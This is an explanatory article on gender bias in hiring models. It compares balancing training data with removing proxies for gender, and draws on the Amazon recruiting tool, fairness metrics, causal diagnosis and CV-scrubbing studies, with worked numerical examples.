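# Fixing gender bias in hiring models: balancing the training data or separating job-relevant factors

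## How a hiring model learns to prefer men or women

A screening model is software that scores or ranks job applications. Employers use such models to cut a long list of applicants to a short one before interviews. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field, put the average response to a job posting at more than 100 candidates. The applicant may supply a CV, a questionnaire, a recorded video interview or a few minutes of play in a computer game. The recruiter decides how much the model's score or ranking counts.

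A hiring model can rate women below equally good men, or the reverse, even when it isn't given anyone's gender. One of the two main proposed fixes is to represent men and women equally in the training data. The other is to remove the features that stand in for gender, or separate them from the features relevant to the job. Researchers, vendors and regulators still disagree about which to use and when.

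### Features, labels and proxies

Engineers train a screening model on past cases, called the training data. Each case has features and a label. The features are the information the model receives about an applicant, such as the words in a CV, a degree or years of experience. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as "was hired" or "performed well". Training adjusts the model until its predictions from the features match the labels as closely as possible. The model then scores new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown.

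Someone has to choose the label a hiring model learns to predict, and the options are more limited than they seem. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 vendors of screening tools in April 2019. Eight of the vendors built their assessments from data on the client's own past and current employees, and vendors generally let the client choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales numbers or how long people stayed. An employer has no such record for the people it turned away. HireVue, which has more than 1,100 customers for its interview software, describes in its *2025 Explainability Statement* models that learn from scores human experts gave to earlier interview answers. Where the people behind the labels judged one gender more harshly, the labels are wrong more often for that gender. This is label bias, and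 the next section covers how to diagnose it.

Leaving gender out of the features, which gives a blind model, does little on its own because the model can infer gender from other features. These features are called proxies, and examples include attendance at a women's college and writing style. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) dismissed blindness as ineffective for this reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, a standard reference on fairness in machine learning.

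In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 old applications, 800 from men and 200 from women. It hired 160 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%). The file has no gender column, but 100 of the women mention a women's team or society, and none of the men do. The employer hired 10 of those 100 women (10%) and 170 of the other 900 applicants (about 19%). A logistic regression, a simple and common model for yes-or-no outcomes, would give the word "women's" on its own a weight of about −0.74. This cuts an applicant's predicted odds of being hired roughly in half, though the calculation used no information about ability. If the engineers delete the word, the model can still use anything else in the applications that differs between men and women.

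Real CVs give a hiring model many clues to an applicant's gender. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, found a significant amount of gendered information in 709,000 CVs from IT firms. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, used biographies from 24,000 artificial applicant profiles, without names, pronouns or titles. Their classifiers still told men from women 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate for real applicants could be higher or lower. Some clues are obvious, such as "husband", which *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025), an experiment on a CV-scoring model, found among the words that one language model associated with women working in education.

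A model can also learn to prefer men because its training data includes few women. *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank's lending model. Training looks for the best overall fit, so if most past borrowers were men, the patterns that predict repayment among men dominate. The model may then predict lower repayment for women even if the women in the data repaid more reliably. The guidance lists past discrimination as a separate cause, though both can affect the same employer. If prejudiced staff rejected women more often, the model is likely to reproduce that pattern.

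### The Amazon recruiting tool

The best-known case is a tool that Amazon built and abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that an Amazon team had been writing programs since 2014 to review job applicants' CVs. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. One of Dastin's sources said the aim was an engine that would take in 100 CVs and return the five people to hire.

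The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The training data were CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as coding, which is unsurprising because a skill everybody lists doesn't help tell applicants apart. Wording can, and the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two all-women's colleges.

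By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. It edited the programs to make them neutral to these particular terms, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in other ways that could prove discriminatory. Their concern is understandable, because each model had 50,000 terms and an edit only deals with the ones somebody has noticed.

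Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope for the project. Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random. The project's end is therefore poor evidence that engineers cannot repair a gender gap. Amazon kept a much-reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. It states on an undated page of its website that it uses machine learning to move some applicants forward for certain types of role, and that it monitors the outcomes by gender and race.

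Nearly all of Dastin's story comes from five anonymous sources, and the detail about verbs comes from only one of them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on the rankings alone, and Amazon did not deny that recruiters had looked at them. Dastin does not give the share of women among the CVs, the size of the penalty, or the label the models learned to predict.

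Later accounts fill in the missing label differently. Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes (2026), in *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law*, describe the training data as the CVs of previous successful applicants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the tool learned which words predicted rejection and found other proxies after the edits, whereas Dastin's sources said only that it might. The label matters for any diagnosis because a tool that learned from successful CVs alone would score resemblance to past hires, and a woman's CV would lose points for being unusual. A tool that learned from both hires and rejections would penalise "women's" only if the word were relatively more common among the rejected.

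So much about the Amazon case is unknown that it supports more than one reading. Cofone and colleagues, who are legal scholars, argue that the data included too few women's CVs for Amazon to identify the women likely to succeed. They consider whether artificial CVs could have filled the gap, but note that creating them would require assumptions about how far past decisions had unfairly left women out, and whether the women who merit an interview resemble the women or the men Amazon had already hired. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, emphasises stand-ins for gender. In her account, software that looks for CVs like those of a mostly male workforce is virtually certain to reproduce that workforce, and Amazon's did so through colleges, clubs and verbs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic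 AI* treats the data as an accurate record of men being hired, with no errors for cleaning to correct. One remedy it offers is to reweight the examples, though it admits that this builds in a judgement about how the world should have been.

### Two ways to measure a gap

People who say a model is biased may have either of two measurements in mind. The selection-rate gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom the model selects:

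P(selected | man) − P(selected | woman)

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the model selects 30 men and 20 women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The qualified-candidate gap makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

P(selected | man, qualified) − P(selected | woman, qualified)

Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women could do the job well, and the model selects 28 of the qualified men (70%) and 18 of the qualified women (45%), a gap of 25 points. Hardt and colleagues call equal selection rates for all men and women "demographic parity" and equal selection rates for qualified men and women "equal opportunity". They argue for equal opportunity.

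A model can close either gap and leave the other open, as two invented models show. Each has 100 male and 100 female applicants.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 men, 40 women | 60 men, 30 women |
| Selected | 40 men, 40 women | 48 men, 24 women |
| Both qualified and selected | 36 men, 20 women | 48 men, 24 women |
| Selection-rate gap | 0 | 24 points |
| Qualified-candidate gap | 40 points (90% against 50%) | 0 (80% against 80%) |

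Model A picks equal numbers of men and women but chooses badly among the women, rejecting half of the qualified ones and selecting 20 unqualified ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Model B treats qualified men and women alike, and its selection rates differ only because fewer women in this pool are qualified. An employer that required equal selection rates here would have to reject a model that made no mistakes, which is Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity.

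Their own measure, though, assumes the label is right about who is qualified. If the figure of 30 qualified women comes from reviewers who underrated women, Model B's zero means very little. The selection-rate gap doesn't use the label, so biased labels cannot distort it. Raghavan and colleagues found that, in 2019, every vendor making a concrete claim about bias aimed for similar selection rates.

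### The two remedies

Balancing the training data means giving women's applications as much influence on the model as men's. An employer can collect more applications from women, generate artificial ones, drop some of the men's, or give each woman's application more weight. A model fits the most common kind of case best, so one trained on few women's applications will make more mistakes about women, and better data on women should reduce those mistakes. The ICO notes that where a shortage of data drives the unequal results, collecting more can both raise overall accuracy and make the share of correct predictions more equal between groups. When imbalance is the problem, it suggests adding data on under-represented groups or removing some on over-represented ones. Cofone and colleagues accept that added data can help if the assumptions behind the data hold.

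The second remedy is to score applicants on job-relevant factors, the features that predict how well a person would do the job, whatever their gender. Engineers delete the proxies for gender, reduce their weight, or alter the model internally so that gender no longer influences the result. Supporters can argue that it is unfair to mark an applicant down for belonging to a chess club, however many women are in the data, and that a model cannot do so if the club is not among its inputs. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys are among the researchers working on this approach, and they interpret the Amazon case as a proxy problem. Raghavan and colleagues report that two vendors, HireVue and the game-based testing firm pymetrics, were early to use it. When a test found a gap in selection rates, they removed features highly correlated with the protected attribute, or reduced their weight, and then tested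 again. Both companies said this could shrink the gap considerably with little loss of predictive accuracy. The ICO also lends the approach some support, warning that removing gender from the inputs is unlikely to be enough while proxies remain.

Some vendors use both methods. In *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, a March 2026 datasheet for its candidate-scoring product, Workday states that it balances the percentages of positive and negative examples for each group in the training data and removes features correlated with gender. According to an earlier datasheet, *Responsible AI at HiredScore*, the scoring system never receives gender, which Workday uses only to balance the training set and test the result. Neither datasheet gives figures for how much of a gap either step removes.

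## Finding the cause of a gender gap

A remedy aimed at the wrong cause may leave a gender gap unchanged, and hiring totals rarely reveal the cause. For example, two hypothetical employers each had 800 male and 200 female applicants, and each hired 320 of the men (40%) and 40 of the women (20%). At employer A, half the applicants of each gender were qualified, but recruiters hired 80% of the qualified men and only 40% of the qualified women. At employer B, half the men and a quarter of the women were qualified, and recruiters hired 80% of the qualified applicants of each gender.

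| | A: men | A: women | B: men | B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| Hired | 320 | 40 | 320 | 40 |
| Qualified | 400 | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| Share of qualified hired | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Qualified but rejected | 80 | 60 | 80 | 10 |

The two employers look the same in the first two rows, but their gender gaps have different causes. Employer A has label bias, because its recruiters rejected 60 qualified women, who are now recorded as failures. Employer B's recruiters treated qualified men and women alike, and its gap comes from the applicant pool.

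To tell the two apart, an employer needs a measure of ability that doesn't come from its recruiters and that covers the people they rejected. One option is a work-sample test, in which applicants do a piece of the job and markers score it without knowing their gender. If each employer tested 50 of its rejected women, about 19 would pass at employer A and about 3 at employer B. If each tested 50 of its rejected men, about 8 would pass at either employer.

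Label bias and differences in the pool are two of five common causes, and an employer may have several at once.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Women's labels are worse than their work | Compare labels with a work sample |
| Selective labels | No outcomes for rejected applicants | Compare the picks of strict and lenient recruiters |
| Too few women | More errors about women than about men | Plot learning curves by gender |
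| Proxies | Features reveal gender | Predict gender from the features |
| Differences in the pool | Gap shrinks among similarly qualified applicants | Compare selection rates within each job and qualification level |

### Label bias

*Decoding Gender Bias* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2024) compares labels with work samples, using about 60,000 mock interviews from a website where software engineers practise by interviewing each other over video. The interviewers rated women's code and problem solving 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). Differences in automated test results explained only half of that gap. The researchers then had computer science students rate a sample of the same code without video, and the gap disappeared, whether or not the students saw the coder's first name.

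These were practice sessions, so nobody's job depended on the ratings. But a model trained on interview scores like these would underrate women whose code other raters found equally good. Showing the interviewers automated test results did not reduce the gap, so an employer can't assume that objective information will correct its interviewers' scores.

Feld, Ip and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech*, advertised a real programming job and gave applicants a Python test. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly. Programmers and HR professionals, who were offered a bonus for accuracy, then guessed the applicants' scores from basic CV details. Their guesses were 0.12 standard deviations lower for women than for men. This gap almost disappeared when they also saw the result of an aptitude or personality test. The mock interviews had a different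 result, perhaps because the assessors in this study never met the applicants.

The Python study also shows how hard it is to check labels well. Only 331 of the 816 people invited attempted the test, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. The final sample had about 70 women, too few to usually detect a real difference of 0.12 standard deviations. An employer would need to test roughly 1,000 people of each gender to detect a difference that small reliably. Fifty rejected women are enough to tell employer A from employer B only because the two differ so much.

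### Selective labels

Employers have performance records only for the people they hired, a limitation researchers call the selective labels problem. Recruiters make this problem worse by using information that never reaches the dataset. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of what happens in an in-person interview.

Whether a model inherits the prejudice in past hiring depends on the label it is trained to predict, as Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?*. Their example is race, but the reasoning carries over to gender. Suppose a manager hires women only if they are outstanding at interview, but hires men who are merely good. The women hired will then tend to outperform the men with similar CVs. A model trained on the job performance of past hires will learn to favour women, and the more prejudiced the manager, the more it will favour them.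 Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

If the model is trained to predict who was hired, it learns the manager's prejudice instead. The same happens if engineers include rejected applicants and record their missing performance as poor. Employer A's model would therefore mark women down if trained on hiring decisions, and might mark them up if trained on performance.

The reversal is unreliable. It requires a fair performance label, so it would disappear if managers underrated women on the job. The model must also have gender as an input or be able to infer it accurately, because otherwise the effect can go either way. Rambachan and Roth tested their result on New York police searches, and hiring may not fit their assumptions. The distortion can also hurt women. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes a model, trained on hires, that understates women's performance compared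 with men who have the same recorded characteristics. This would happen if the men had faced a tougher interview.

When applications are assigned to recruiters at random, researchers can test whether recruiters act on useful information missing from the data. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) did this with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm that assigned applicants at random and rejected 95% of them at the CV stage. Some recruiters were more lenient than others. If recruiters had been acting on such information, the people whom strict recruiters picked should have done better later on than the people whom lenient recruiters picked, but they did no better. This made it more reasonable to estimate how rejected applicants would have done from the results of similar applicants who got an interview. The paper did so by giving more weight to interviewees who resembled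 the rejected applicants.

The firm had no overall gender gap, with women making up 33% of applicants and 34% of hires. A conventional model trained on its interview results would have raised women's share of interviews but cut Black and Hispanic applicants' share from 9.4% to 4.2%, so selective labels can affect groups in different directions. Li and colleagues mostly measured success by whether the firm later hired the person. Their test would therefore not detect prejudice in the later interviews, and an employer using it would still need to check the labels for bias.

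### Too few women

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, propose a way to test whether a shortage of examples is behind a model's extra mistakes about one group. Engineers train the model on larger and larger samples and plot its error rate for men and for women separately. Such plots, called learning curves, tend to follow the formula

error(n) = αn^(−β) + δ

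Here n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β determine how high the curve starts and how fast it falls, and δ is the error that would remain no matter how many examples the engineers added.

Suppose the error rate for women is 25% after training on 100 women, 20% after 400 and 17.5% after 1,600. Each fourfold increase halves the distance to a floor of 15%. If the error rate for men has already settled at 15%, more women's applications should close most of the gap. If the women's error rate had instead levelled off at 20%, more of the same data wouldn't help. The employer would then need features that predict women's performance better, or a more flexible model. Chen and colleagues proved that where the available features predict outcomes less well for one group, no model can equalise the errors without additional information or worse predictions.

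They tested the method on incomes, deaths in intensive care and book reviews, but not on hiring, where it could plausibly help. They also warn that the floor is hard to estimate from small samples, which is a problem for an employer with data on few women. The curves measure error against the label, so if the labels consistently underrate women, a model can match them closely and produce reassuring curves for both genders.

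The women in the file may also be unrepresentative. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses a case in which successful members of one group are especially likely to be missing. For example, if 60 of 90 women with strong CVs would do well in the job, but 40 of those 60 are missing from the file, the file contains 20 successes and 30 failures. A model that can infer gender then fits the file best by rejecting every woman with a strong CV. Collecting more records in the same way would not fix this. The learning curves would not reveal it either, because the records used for checking also under-represent successful women.

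### Proxies

Engineers can look for proxies for gender by training a second model to predict gender from the features the hiring model uses. Islev, Gaebler and Goel did this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, after neutralising names, pronouns and other obvious signals. Given a random man and woman, their model still identified which was which correctly 81.3% of the time.

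Gender leakage does not create a gap by itself. Islev and colleagues derived a formula for what happens when the labels favour men by a fixed average amount:

added bias = (men's average boost − women's average boost) × leakage

In this formula, leakage is the change in the estimated probability that an applicant is a man when researchers switch the gender signals in the application. It was 0.91 for the unneutralised applications. The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct, then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points. With b = 1, the added bias is 2 × 0.91, or about 1.8 points in men's favour. If leakage is zero, the formula gives no added bias, even when the labels are very unfair. When the researchers set b at 2.5, women almost disappeared from the model's top fifth of applicants.

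The same study found that a model can respond to gender signals even when its labels are fair. When trained on the scores before any tampering, the model favoured female versions of applications by 0.64 points (plus or minus 0.56). The officers' scores showed no significant gender difference after controlling for detailed qualifications. The model's features probably left out some qualities that mattered to the officers and were more common among women, so the model used gender signals as a substitute. Adding richer information removed almost all of the bias.

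Islev and colleagues suggest that the penalty on the word "women's" in Amazon's hiring tool could also have come from missing information about applicants' skills, although most accounts blame biased hiring. An employer can test for this by adding better measures of those skills and retraining the model. If the penalty on a word disappears, missing information was probably the cause. If it remains, the labels are worth checking.

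### Explainable and unlawful differences in the pool

Sometimes fewer women than men in the applicant pool have a qualification the job needs. In *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*, Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) separate the part of a gap that this difference explains from the rest. If more male applicants are highly educated, and education is a legitimate criterion, the resulting difference in hiring is explainable. They call the remaining gap illegal discrimination, though a court might not agree.

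A shorter paper by the same researchers, Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, gives the calculation. For each level of the explanatory factor, they average men's and women's selection rates. They then work out what share of each gender would succeed if everyone at a given level faced that average rate:

explainable gap = Σ [P(level | man) − P(level | woman)] × average rate at that level

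Their example is an imaginary university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants.

| | Medicine | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 800 apply, 15% admitted | 200 apply, 35% admitted |
| Men | 200 apply, 25% admitted | 800 apply, 45% admitted |
| Average rate | 20% | 40% |

The university admits 41% of the men and 19% of the women overall, a gap of 22 points. If each course admitted everyone at the average of its rates for men and women, the university would admit 36% of the men and 24% of the women. So 12 points come from women's tendency to choose the more competitive course, and 10 are unexplained. The split depends on how one defines a fair rate. Using each course's overall rate (17% and 43%) would leave only 6.4 points unexplained. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject that option because it makes the course with more women look more selective than it is, which attributes some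 of the bias to the course.

For the two employers, the factor is whether an applicant is qualified. At employer A, the qualified share is 50% for both genders, so none of the 20-point gap is explainable. At employer B, the explainable gap is (50% − 25%) × 80%, which accounts for the whole 20 points. The calculation is reliable only if qualification is measured accurately. If employer A's recruiters had also decided who counted as qualified, and passed only 50 of the 100 qualified women, its figures would match employer B's.

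The choice of factor also matters. In the US census data that Žliobaitė and colleagues used, a field recording whether someone is a husband or a wife appears to explain much of the income gap between men and women, but only because it reveals their gender. The researchers leave this choice to the law or to domain experts, and which factors may count in hiring is a separate question.

Employers should also make the comparison separately for each job. At Berkeley in 1973, graduate departments together admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, yet a comparison by department found a small bias in favour of women. Combined figures can also hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines recommendations by the testing firm pymetrics, points out that a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still recommend equal numbers of men and women overall.

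### Whether to correct for a gap in the pool

A gap in the pool may result from earlier discrimination. Fabris and colleagues note that employers treat past experience as a basic sign of suitability, and that most field experiments find discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs. If other firms behaved like employer A for years, fewer women would have the experience that employer B asks for. Technology can add to the gap. One professional network's software recommended women as contacts less often than men with similar success rates.

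Some people think employer B should compensate. Women can't get experience if every firm waits for another to provide it, and a firm that accepts the existing pool helps keep it that way. Islev and colleagues, whose method ignores gender, acknowledge that decision-makers may want to consider group membership to address historical inequities, and that their method may prevent this. Li and colleagues cite evidence that even temporary affirmative action can produce lasting gains in minority representation.

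The argument against equal hiring rates is that employer B would have to treat today's applicants unequally to make up for something it may not have done. To hire 40% of its female applicants, it would have to hire 80 women, but only 50 are qualified. If it lowered the men's rate instead, it would turn away qualified men. Kamiran and colleagues regard removing an explainable difference as reverse discrimination. Islev and colleagues add that forcing equal rates can penalise whichever group is better qualified, which will sometimes be women.

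The disagreement is mainly about who should bear the burden of past unfairness, and measuring the current applicants cannot settle it. Some employers try to change the applicant pool. Li and colleagues list Microsoft, Dell and JP Morgan Chase among the companies that offer scholarships and internships to people from low-income and under-represented groups. These programs don't change the selection standard, but they do little for the women applying now.

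## Removing gender clues from applications

Engineers who want to hide gender from a screening model usually start by deleting the gender field, names, pronouns and other openly gendered words from the applications. They then look for proxies for gender in what is left and decide which ones to drop. That decision is the hardest step because some proxies also help predict how well a person would do the job.

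The model doesn't receive applicants' gender, but the engineers still need a record of it to find proxies for gender and check whether removing them helped.

### Scrubbing CVs

Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well removing gender clues hides gender, using 709,000 CVs from eight US IT firms. The data included each applicant's self-reported gender and whether the firm called the person back. The researchers first deleted names, email addresses, LinkedIn IDs and web links, then gendered words such as "sorority", "waitress" and "salesman", and finally every hobby on Wikipedia's list of hobbies.

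At each stage they had a model predict gender from the remaining text and reported its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the measure Islev and colleagues used. AUROC is the chance that the model, given a random man and a random woman, correctly tells which is which. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Men and women often apply for different jobs, so a model could predict gender well just by telling receptionists from engineers. Parasurama and Sedoc therefore paired men's CVs with women's CVs that had the same degree and field, similar skills and a similar amount of experience. This left 348,000 CVs. They also calculated the AUROC among applicants to the same job.

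| Removed from the CVs | Model predicting gender | AUROC | AUROC within the same job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all CVs) | Word counts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Nothing (matched CVs) | Word counts | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names and IDs | Word counts | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Also gendered words | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same | Language model | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Also the 1,000 most telling features | Language model | 0.78 | 0.77 |
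| Also the top 10,000 | Language model | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Also the top 20,000 | Language model | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Also the top 40,000 | Language model | 0.54 | 0.52 |

On the matched CVs, scrubbing cut the word-count model's score from 0.85 to 0.75, and most of the drop came from removing names and IDs. But BigBird, a language model that takes account of context and style, scored 0.82 on the same scrubbed CVs. An employer that checks its scrubbing with a word-count model could therefore overestimate how much it has hidden. The check should use a model at least as capable as the one that will screen the applicants.

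Some clues remained because the word lists had gaps. The list of gendered words included "he", "she", "her" and "him" but left out "his", "brother", "actress" and "mom", all four of which were among the words that most helped BigBird predict gender. "Ballet" was also among them, even though the researchers had deleted hobbies. Other clues would be hard to put on any list, such as "tasked", "founded" and "competed", which pointed to men, and "organized", "volunteered" and "collaboratively", which pointed to women.

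Gender became almost impossible to predict only after the researchers had removed 40,000 features. They didn't retrain BigBird after each deletion, but ran the existing model on test CVs with the features removed. A retrained model could have learned to use clues that the first one had ignored, so the later figures in the table may understate the leakage.

Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screening model to predict callbacks. With somewhat more than 10,000 deletions, they could lower the gender score to about 0.7 without hurting the screening model. Further deletions made it less accurate, and they concluded that hiding gender completely would reduce accuracy significantly. The size of this loss is uncertain because they appear to have tested the screening model on the altered CVs without retraining it, which would exaggerate the loss. Accuracy here also means agreement with the firms'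 callbacks, so if recruiters favoured men, a model that can't detect gender would agree with them less often. They don't report whether the deletions changed how many women the model would have selected.

Chatbots that write CVs may be adding new gender clues. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several language models write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles, changing only the applicant's name. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A word-based classifier could still tell the "male" CVs from the "female" ones, with an AUROC of 0.90 for ChatGPT's CVs, 0.92 for Gemini's and 0.75 for those written by Qwen, an open model. Much of the difference came from one word choice: the models tended to use *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, for women, while for men ChatGPT preferred *Fachmann* and Gemini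 preferred *Profi*.

An engineer could merge these synonyms once someone had noticed them, but a standard list of gendered words would not include *Fachkraft*. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out when they ask a chatbot for help. They studied CVs written entirely by AI, and the effect may be weaker or stronger when people edit the text.

### What scrubbing does to the gap

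Hiding gender is useful only if it changes who gets selected. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Bias in Bios* with 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which stated the person's occupation, and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. Recruiting software might make similar predictions when it searches the web for surgeons.

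Before scrubbing, the word-count model recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. This is a qualified-candidate gap of 16.5 points, since everyone counted was a surgeon. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but 11.6% of those the model recognised. In most occupations, the model did worse on whichever gender was in the minority. An employer that used such a model to find candidates would make an existing imbalance larger.

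The researchers then deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but some occupations still had large gaps, which still tended to go against the minority gender. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-count model. When the researchers took equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, a classifier could still correctly predict gender from the scrubbed text up to 68.2% of the time. Their neural network also gave more weight to the word "women" after scrubbing, so it had partly replaced the deleted clues with another one.

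*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi, 2019) repeated the experiment with a similar neural network and a longer list of deletions. The average gap fell from 9.1 to 7.0 points, and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.4%. A classifier that used the network's internal representation guessed gender correctly 86% of the time before scrubbing and 68% after. Scrubbing therefore removed half of the classifier's advantage over chance but less than a quarter of the gap.

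The labels in this dataset are people's stated occupations, so they can contain little of the bias found in hiring decisions. If the labels were biased hiring decisions, the remaining gender clues could do more harm, as Islev and colleagues' formula implies.

### Finding the remaining proxies

A gender classifier shows how much an application reveals about gender overall, but engineers also need to know which features reveal it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, shows that measuring each feature's correlation with gender misses rare features. Sharma works at the lender Upstart and had credit decisions in mind, but the problem is the same in hiring.

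Suppose 5,000 people apply for a job, 1,000 of them women, and 50 of the women list a women's college. Listing such a college has a correlation of only 0.20 with gender. Its AUROC for predicting gender is 0.525, close to guessing, because it doesn't distinguish between men and women among the other 4,950 applicants. Yet everyone who lists such a college is a woman, and a flexible model can learn to give those 50 applicants lower scores.

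Sharma's test looks at the most revealing value of each feature. It flags the feature if the share of women among people with that value reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the share of women among all applicants, and B is how many times more common a value must be among women than among men for the test to flag it. In the example, π is 0.2. Sharma uses a B of 19 for illustration, which gives a threshold of 83%. At that threshold, the test flags the women's colleges. A B of 3 would lower the threshold to 43% and flag many more features. Choosing B is a judgement, and Sharma suggests basing it on the scores of features that reviewers have already accepted. Engineers should repeat the test for men, and they need a margin of error, because a value shared by three people can easily look revealing by chance.

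The test checks one feature at a time, but several features that each look harmless can reveal gender when combined. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history. After dropping the flagged features, engineers should therefore retrain the gender classifier on all the remaining features together.

### Deciding which features to drop

To decide what to do with a feature, engineers can score how well it predicts gender and how well it predicts the label. They should calculate both scores among applicants to the same job. Otherwise a word such as "forklift" will look like a strong proxy for gender mainly because men and women apply for different jobs.

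| | Weak predictor of the label | Strong predictor of the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak predictor of gender** | Makes little difference, such as the font of a CV | Keep, such as a programming test score |
| **Strong predictor of gender** | Drop, such as a women's chess club | Hard case, such as years of experience |

*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) proposed a similar pair of scores for trained models, one measuring how closely part of the model is associated with gender and the other how much that part influences the decision. For a field that records people as husbands or wives, it suggests that the ideal solution would be to remove the gender but keep the marital status, for example by recording both as "married".

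The score for predicting the label can mislead if the label is biased. In the invented example of 1,000 old applications, the word "women's" looks like a useful predictor of rejection. But the employer hired 10% of women whether or not they mentioned a women's team or society, so the word predicted rejection only because it revealed gender. Engineers should check whether a feature predicts the label among women alone and among men alone. This check would miss bias from recruiters who particularly disliked women's societies, since the word would then predict rejection among women too. To address that, the employer needs a fairer label, such as a work-sample score.

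It also helps to measure how much a feature improves predictions beyond what the others provide. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) suggests comparing how well the model predicts with and without the proxy. If the model already has good measures of skill, it may be possible to remove a proxy that looked useful without making predictions worse.

A feature can pass all these checks and still be hard to judge. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 75 places, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women have five years' experience. Of the experienced applicants, 60% would do the job well, against 40% of the rest, and these rates are the same for men and women. A model that uses experience picks the 75 experienced people, and 45 of them do well. If the model has no other useful information, then without experience it picks at random, and only about 36 do well.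 The selection-rate gap falls from 25 points to about zero. Which result is better depends on how much the employer needs the experience and whether women had a fair chance to get it.

A compromise is to keep the feature in a less revealing form. If performance stops improving after five years of experience, the employer can record "five or more" and hide who has twenty. Sharma gives a similar example from lending, where capping the length of someone's credit history could stop it from revealing their age. Sharma also tested an automatic version, in which a second model adjusts each person's value using their other features. On census data, removing education from a model that predicted high incomes lowered its AUROC from 0.896 to 0.887. Using the adjusted feature instead recovered 51% to 89% of that loss, depending on how strongly the second model hid membership in a racial group. Nobody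 appears to have tried this in hiring. It would make scores harder to explain, because the model would no longer use the applicant's actual education.

Adding or dropping a feature to help women can hurt another group. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* describes a hypothetical model that recommends hiring 60 men and 40 women. Adding applicants' military history changes this to 50 of each but reduces offers to Native Americans.

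### How vendors remove features

Some vendors choose which features to drop by testing the model's selection rates. HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire worked this way when Raghavan and colleagues reviewed their websites in 2019. The usual test was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US regulators. A model passes if the least-selected group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most-selected group's rate.

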